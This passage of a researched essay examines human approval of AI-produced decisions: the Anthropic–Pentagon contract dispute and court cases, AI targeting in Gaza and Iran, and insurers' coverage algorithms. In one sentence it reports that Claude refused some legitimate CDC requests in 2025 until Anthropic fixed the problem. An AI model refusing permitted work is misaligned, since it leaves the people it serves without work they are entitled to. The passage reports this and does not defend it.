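Hegseth's public reply was abusive in places, but it contained a serious argument. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. Michael Walzer's point that a navigator's skill does not entitle him to choose the destination also seems to support Hegseth, because building a good model gives a company no special authority over war.

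There was a practical side to the argument too. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to pick up the telephone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty that a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. (Joel Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government.)

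Amodei accepted most of this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Declining to sell software for autonomous weapons seems no more like taking command of the army than declining to make landmines does. But the comparison depends on the army being able to buy elsewhere. If only three companies could build the best models and all three wrote the same exclusion into their contracts, they would have made something close to a law that nobody had voted for. The department was not in that position in February. Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns.

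Hegseth's argument also supports Congress at least as well as it supports the Secretary of War. Because Congress has not prohibited autonomous weapons, a contract for any lawful use leaves their use to the department's own policy. Michael was the undersecretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

### What other suppliers accepted

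OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to the extract OpenAI published, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The policy in question is Directive 3000.09, which lets a weapon select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. So although the clause sounds close to what Anthropic wanted, it adds very little to the limits the department could already set for itself.

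OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards. Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked, and he later apologised for the message's tone. Hegseth's memorandum applies to every supplier, so any company that signs a new AI contract with the department has to accept the any-lawful-use term in some form. Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google disagreed with this and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

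### The blacklisting and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even outside defence. The formal determination, issued on 3 March, rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

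Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had made two designations under different statutes, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The two courts disagreed with each other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and gave judgment mainly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department is running it. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned" with the company's moral and policy judgments.

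That worry has some basis, because a supplier's values influence how a model behaves whatever the contract permits. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. But the worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin left the department free to choose a different supplier. By her reasoning, Hegseth's argument about elected authority justified ending the contract but not the punishment that followed.

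The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, deferred more to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation, saying that it would not lightly manage "how, and through whom, the Department of War secures vital AI technology" during a war. On 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

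At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping Claude out of weapons. Because this objection depends on the model's current unpredictability, it was awkward for the company in court, since a model too unpredictable to fire a missile may also be too unpredictable for other military work.

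On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear it. For now, one designation stands and a judge has held the other unlawful, but neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

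### The Catholic ethicists' brief

Fourteen Catholic scholars did address that question, in a brief supporting Anthropic. OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown* names Charles Camosy, Joseph Vukov, Brian Boyd and Brian Patrick Green as the four who wrote the argument. They argue that just war theory requires a person to judge, for each use of force, whether the harm is proportionate and whether civilians are safe from attack. They say these judgments take practical wisdom and are "not mere pattern matching", so a lethal autonomous weapon could never meet the conditions for fighting justly. Vukov also raised the responsibility gap, according to Crux.

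The fourteen scholars called their position "more strident" than the company's. They would oppose these weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable", whereas Amodei's statement implies that Anthropic might one day help to build them. If Anthropic decided that a future version of Claude was good enough and dropped the exclusion, the scholars would have to oppose the company they had defended. They would also have to reject the American directive, because its reviews test how well a weapon works and whether a commander can use it as intended, so a perfectly reliable weapon should pass.

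Other religious groups supported Anthropic. The docket lists a brief from the Faith Family Technology Network, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility joined a brief from a group of investors and business associations.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States has accepted a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even a government that expects machines to outperform soldiers has reason to keep this decision for people, because a mistaken launch could kill millions and start a war that nobody could stop. It also has no record of past nuclear wars on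 which to train or test a system.

The following month Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act, making it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreement has been harder to reach at the UN, where the United States and Russia voted in late 2025 against a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

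The Lima statement covers less than the American promise of 2022, because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the information behind that decision. If software analyzing satellite data reported 200 incoming missiles, a president might have ten minutes to respond. The president would still decide whether to launch, as Biden and Xi agreed a person must, but would have no time to find out whether the missiles exist, and the statement does not require anyone to check the warning. It is also not a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to verify what software the other has connected to its nuclear forces.

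## AI target lists with human approval in Gaza and later wars

Israeli intelligence officers in Gaza reportedly approved attacks thousands of times on people whom software had picked out. Like a president who receives a missile warning from software, they reportedly had the final decision but depended on the software for the facts. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say that people made every one of these decisions, while critics say that they only signed off on the software's choices.

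### How Lavender and the Gospel reportedly work

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) marks buildings and other structures, and Lavender rates people. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Their investigation of 3 April 2024, which TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools.

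By their account, the data came from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Developers trained the software on records of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. According to The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, a person's score could rise because they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. These indirect signs of militancy are less reliable in wartime, because families who flee bombing also change address and, according to one of the officers, people in Gaza change phones all the time.

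A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to pick out civilians who communicated in similar ways.

Someone has to choose how high a score puts a person on the list. Lowering that cutoff could add thousands of names without anyone reviewing the individual files. A senior officer, whom the investigation calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the list held 37,000 people.

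In earlier wars, officers had approved attacks on the homes of only a few dozen senior commanders, after cross-checking the evidence on each one. About two weeks into this war, the sources said, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. To confirm the identity of alleged junior militants, officers then checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The strike could then go ahead, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family's house.

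### What a 10 per cent error rate implies

Taken at face value, the figures mean that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, or 10 per cent of 37,000. The real number could be quite different. If the staff checked 300 names, for example, sampling error alone would make anything from about 2,400 to 5,000 plausible.

A bigger problem is that 37,000 was the peak. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to bring up police officers and civil defence personnel. If the staff took their sample at a stricter cutoff, the error rate at the peak was probably above 10 per cent. It is also unclear what the staff counted as an error. +972 and Local Call describe the test in one place as "affiliation with Hamas" and in another as membership of its military wing. Because Hamas governed Gaza, a government clerk could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian.

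People on the list were not necessarily attacked, and no public record shows how many wrongly marked people died. But the check on sex could catch only wrongly marked women. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had passed to a son, a brother or a stranger. The check would not catch a man holding such a phone.

The error rate also excludes the other people in the target's house. Two of the sources said the army permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If a strike killed a correctly identified man and ten of his relatives, the army's measure would count no error, and even a perfectly accurate system would not have saved the relatives. People set that ratio and chose to attack homes at night. In practice, this resembles the form of reservation in which people set a rule and a machine applies it, although officially the software's output was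 only advice.

B. defended the method with an argument similar to Ronald Arkin's. He said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about grieving soldiers, but none of the sources gave an error rate for officers working without Lavender, so nobody can compare their accuracy with Lavender's.

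### The Israeli military's account

The army rejects most of this. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. The AI Incident Database reproduces the statement in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

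In a longer account, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes a process involving three people. An analyst independently examines the evidence and identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander weighs the expected civilian harm in that case and decides whether to strike. The army says that neither a suggestion from the Gospel nor a person's presence in Lavender may be the only basis for an attack, and that the tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors.

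Much of this describes the rules, while the six officers described what they and their colleagues did, so both accounts could be accurate if officers relaxed the rules under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. On other points one side must be wrong. For example, the army says it never assesses civilian harm by category, which is incompatible with a standing allowance of 15 to 20 deaths.

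Footage the journalists obtained of a 2023 lecture is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the army does not try to predict who is a militant. In the lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the decisions.

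The scoring is fairly well supported, since three people interviewed by the Washington Post also described it. The other figures rest on the unnamed officers alone. Four of them gave the number 37,000, and the 20 seconds is B.'s description of his own practice, which may not have been typical. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the army's digital tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, use faulty data and inexact approximations. But the group acknowledges in its summary, *Gaza*, that it could not document when and where the army used them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* makes the same reservation about the reported claims, because the army has not opened its systems to outsiders. If those systems record when an officer opened and approved each target, the army could settle much of the argument by releasing the times.

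### Maven

American officials are more open about their own system. Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme for labelling objects in drone footage. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stores. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to $1.3 billion in May 2025. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with stable funding, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets.

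Maven also does much of the planning after a target is selected. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes the direction of attack and the munitions. An officer may therefore be approving a finished plan. The Conversation's *Gaza war* (2024) quotes a Bloomberg report that an operator can sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Two minutes was already a short time to review a target, so Maven made an existing problem worse.

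The largest documented use is in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and the total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster. By July he was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory.

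Anthropic's language model Claude runs inside Maven. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on lethal autonomous warfare, but either use is compatible with that ban as long as an officer approves each target.

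### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the account of what went wrong comes from officials speaking to reporters.

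The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database, which continued to list the site as military. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises the American reporting that these details come from. Some of Cooper's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

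In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not the new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that reviewers with the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. By September, the Pentagon's investigators were listing overreliance on AI among several causes. These explanations are compatible, because some people failed to update the record and others approved the target partly because they assumed the software had checked it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures even if it did not create the faulty intelligence.

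Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

### Why definitions of autonomous weapons miss this software

Lavender and Maven fall outside the Geneva definition because an officer approves the target before anyone fires, however briefly.

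As a result, the American directive requires two rounds of senior approval for a drone that hunts tanks in one valley but none for software that lists 37,000 people, which is an odd ranking of risks. In Gaza, one program rated a man, another reported that he was home, and an aircraft dropped the bomb. Each of these could count as a tool under human control, even if the people linking them contributed very little.

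The drafters of weapons rules had a reason not to cover all software used in targeting. A definition that broad would include a digital map, or a spreadsheet of phone numbers sorted by how often they had called a militant. A separate rule could cover only software that names or ranks particular people or objects for attack. States may be able to discuss such a rule in a new UN forum on military uses of AI in general, which Vestner and Cleobury (2026) describe in *AI in the Military Domain*.

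### What a rule would need

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The cases of Gaza and Minab suggest what a rule would have to require in addition to human approval.

One possible requirement is a minimum review time for each target. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could approve them all in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in about 23 eight-hour days. That is expensive, but an army at war can find 100 analysts. The rule would need an exception for immediate threats, such as a crew about to launch a rocket. A cap on how many targets one officer may approve in a day would probably work better than a minimum time, because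 an officer can meet the minimum by leaving a file open without reading it.

Besides enough time, the approver needs recent evidence that the software did not use. More time would not have saved the children in Minab if the reviewers had spent it looking at the same outdated record. For a building, the evidence could be a new satellite image compared with an older one. For a person, it must show who is carrying the phone, and a man's voice is not enough to show that. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had in recent years already relied on several intelligence sources, on teams who advised about civilians nearby, and on confirmation that a target was lawful before approval.

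Armies would also have to keep records. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. The strikes killed a student named Abdul-Rahman, and American officials accepted that his death was a mistake. When journalists asked whether AI had helped select the target, Central Command said it had "no way of knowing", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A usable log would show the software's recommendation, the cutoff in force, the age of the data, what the approver opened and for how long. Armies would keep most of it secret, but investigators would have some record to examine.

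Finally, a named person has to be accountable for the decision. Nearly eight months after Minab, the retired general David Petraeus could say only that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Israeli procedure names three roles, which is safer than one if each person checks independently but more dangerous if each assumes that another has checked. The named person also needs the authority to reject a target without having to supply a replacement, unlike B., whose superiors shouted for more targets. The rule should also cover whoever sets the cutoff. One of the Israeli officers said he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling. He later called it a serious decision and said that such decisions were not made at high levels.

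A rule of this kind would still need to carry consequences. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that nothing requires the Pentagon to pause, submit to an independent audit or report publicly after grave civilian harm.

### Using the software to check targets

The same technology could protect civilians if armies used it to take targets off a list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers plan to hit 1,000 buildings and 10 of them have come into civilian use since the last review. A program compares new images with old ones and flags 98 buildings, including 8 of the 10. Analysts who spend half an hour on each flagged building need 49 hours, instead of 500 for a full review, and they cancel the strikes on those 8. An army can accept a much less accurate program for checking targets than for proposing them, because a false alarm only wastes analysts' time, while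 a false recommendation to attack can kill people.

Central Command has moved in this direction since Minab. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes that let Maven reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases by itself.

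There is little evidence so far that targeting software has reduced civilian deaths. The Israeli army says its tools "minimised collateral damage", in a statement reprinted by the NZ Herald, but it has released no data to test this. IEMed (2025) accepts that an accurate system with a high cutoff would lower the risk of killing misidentified civilians, but finds that Israel used its systems to speed up targeting instead. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction in Somalia reduced civilian harm, though the military keeps secret which strikes it supported. He also describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven, which was searching only for vehicles, detected one that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A survivor said they were farm labourers on their way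 home, but the American military rejected his claim.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. He thinks whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

A checking program can make people careless too. In the invented example, it misses two of the ten civilian buildings, and analysts who trust it may stop looking at the 902 it passed. Some of the staff behind the Minab strike reportedly trusted Maven this way before it had the checking feature. Flags also don't help if officers can click past them, as they reportedly did with the alerts about old intelligence. The software would have to block approval of a flagged target until a named officer has looked at new evidence and recorded why the attack should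 go ahead.

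## Algorithms that approve or refuse medical coverage

American health insurers use software much as the Israeli and American militaries do. The software produces an estimate or a recommendation, and a professional signs the decision. An insurer decides only whether to pay, but for most patients that determines whether they get the care, since few people can afford months in a nursing home. Coverage decisions also allocate resources, because insurers pay from a shared pool of premiums and taxes, and money spent on one patient is not available for another, or for shareholders.

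An insurer can refuse at three points. Under prior authorization, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. During a long stay in a facility, the insurer can review whether the patient still qualifies and stop paying. After treatment, it can reject the bill. In each case the usual ground is that the care is not medically necessary under the plan's criteria. Private Medicare plans made nearly 50 million prior-authorization decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. (Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.)

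### nH Predict

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Under Medicare Advantage, a private company provides the coverage for a fixed payment per member, so it keeps much of what it doesn't spend. Since July 2019, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has managed the care of the company's Medicare Advantage patients after they leave hospital, using a tool called nH Predict.

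Suppose an 85-year-old breaks her hip and moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and physiotherapy. nH Predict compares her with about six million earlier patients in a database. It estimates how much function she will regain, how much help she will need at home, how likely she is to return to hospital, and how many days she will stay in the facility. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors and stopped paying even when the patient's own physicians wanted the stay to continue.

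Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. One per cent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Even an average would push staff to offset each long stay with a short one.

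UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict refuses coverage. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, are allowed to approve care but not to refuse it. They send doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, licensed physicians who review the patient's records individually and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or safety equipment before the patient leaves.

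Coordinators also use the tool to help choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. The company stresses that they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment. But an estimate of 17 days could lead a coordinator to check on day 15 instead of day 25, and each check could end the patient's coverage. The tool could therefore shorten stays even if every physician judged each case independently.

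A length-of-stay estimate is also a proxy for how long a patient needs care, based on how long similar patients stayed. If half of those patients went home within 17 days, the other half stayed longer, so even a perfectly accurate median would be the wrong limit for many people. Some of the earlier patients may also have left because their insurer stopped paying. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance telling private plans that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment.

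The lawsuit's best-known number is a 90 per cent error rate, which is the share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth or an outside reviewer reversed. Only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent. It could also be high, since many people that ill lack the energy to appeal. Across all Medicare Advantage plans, patients appealed about 12 per cent of refusals in 2023 and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals, so at least a tenth or so of all refusals were reversed.

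A Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought staff and procedures as well as software, and any of these could have caused it.

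### What the court will decide

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. According to UnitedHealth's plan documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, and the court must determine whether the company followed that rule. In this case, the requirement that people make the decisions comes from a private contract. The court will not rule on whether Lokken needed more care or whether nH Predict is accurate.

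The plaintiffs base part of their claimed loss on the premiums members paid. They argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members paid for a promised review process and would have paid less had they known about nH Predict. On that theory, a member lost money even if every refusal was medically correct, because she paid for human judgment and didn't get it. UnitedHealth invoked the filed-rate doctrine in response, which stops courts from second-guessing prices companies have filed with a regulator.

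In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on what it designed nH Predict to do, whether it meant the tool to replace physicians' judgment, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the coordinators. The company does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code. The case was still in pretrial in early December 2026. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and schedules the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows further scheduling orders in August and September, so those dates may have changed.

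### PxDx

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a much simpler system that works after treatment. It holds a list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure. If a doctor bills for a test and the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for refusal and a Cigna physician signs the refusal. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong investigated the system for the news outlets The Capitol Forum and ProPublica. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), they found that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

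The Israeli officer who described himself as a stamp of approval reported spending 20 seconds on each name, more than 16 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on each PxDx claim. The stakes with PxDx are much lower, as Cigna said in its defence, since most of the claims were for inexpensive tests that patients had already had. Cigna also said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it gets doctors paid faster for routine work. But if the law or the plan requires a physician to judge medical necessity, a physician who never opens the file has not done so, even if everything Cigna said is true. Cigna could have had its doctors approve the list of diagnoses and told customers that software applies it. That would have been the form of reservation in which people set a rule and a machine carries it out.

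Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Drozd (2026), in *Minute Order*, gave them until 15 October 2026 to ask to sue as a class and gave Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request.

### How past spending understated the needs of Black patients

In an older case, from another part of UnitedHealth's business, software measured the wrong thing and people acted on the result. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing support and easier appointments. The press soon identified the program as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum.

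The program predicted each patient's future medical costs without using race and treated the result as a measure of need. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, while those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor for an opinion. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

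The four researchers calculated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients together had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

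Doctors had taken part in the decisions for some of these patients. Their choices corrected a small part of the bias, much less than changing what the algorithm predicted did. They could have noticed that a particular patient was sicker than her score implied, but working through one file at a time, they could not easily have seen that a whole group's scores were too low.

After the study, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. A 2024 federal rule required health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from the tools they use in patient care.

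### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, rarely required prior authorization until 1 January 2026, when CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS encouraged them to use AI.

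According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, which it calculates from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. It pays its ordinary regional contractors only the cost of their reviews. The two main safeguards are that a human clinician must review every refusal and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. CMS also cuts the pay of companies that score poorly on quality.

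The appeal safeguard is weak if few people appeal. Suppose a company keeps 10 per cent of the savings and wrongly refuses 100 devices that cost $20,000 each. (These figures are invented.) If 12 per cent of the patients appeal, as in Medicare Advantage, and all of them win, the company loses its payment for those 12 devices but still collects $2,000 for each of the other 88, or $176,000.

There were problems from the start. On 6 February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three days. Genzeon took responsibility for the backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS also complained of "denial patterns that raise questions" at Virtix Health in Washington. In April, 16 hospitals in Washington State reported that patients were waiting four to eight weeks just for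 approval, whereas whole procedures had previously taken about two weeks.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of records by suing CMS. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and refusals, along with reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious about the letters released in October, which do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

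JAMA published the first results on the use of services the same month. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the pilot states with the rest of the country and found that patients in the pilot states received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months.

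The comparison is fairly convincing because services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, as Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. The data also include patients who are not on Medicare, so the effect on the people subject to the rule may be larger than the averages suggest. Neprash said the study could not determine whether the care that patients missed was wasteful or necessary, which is the most important question for judging the pilot. The study also measured prior authorization as a whole, so it doesn't show what the AI added.

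WISeR's future is uncertain. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering its repeal, but a House committee had approved a ban on funding it. The stopgap law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### State laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

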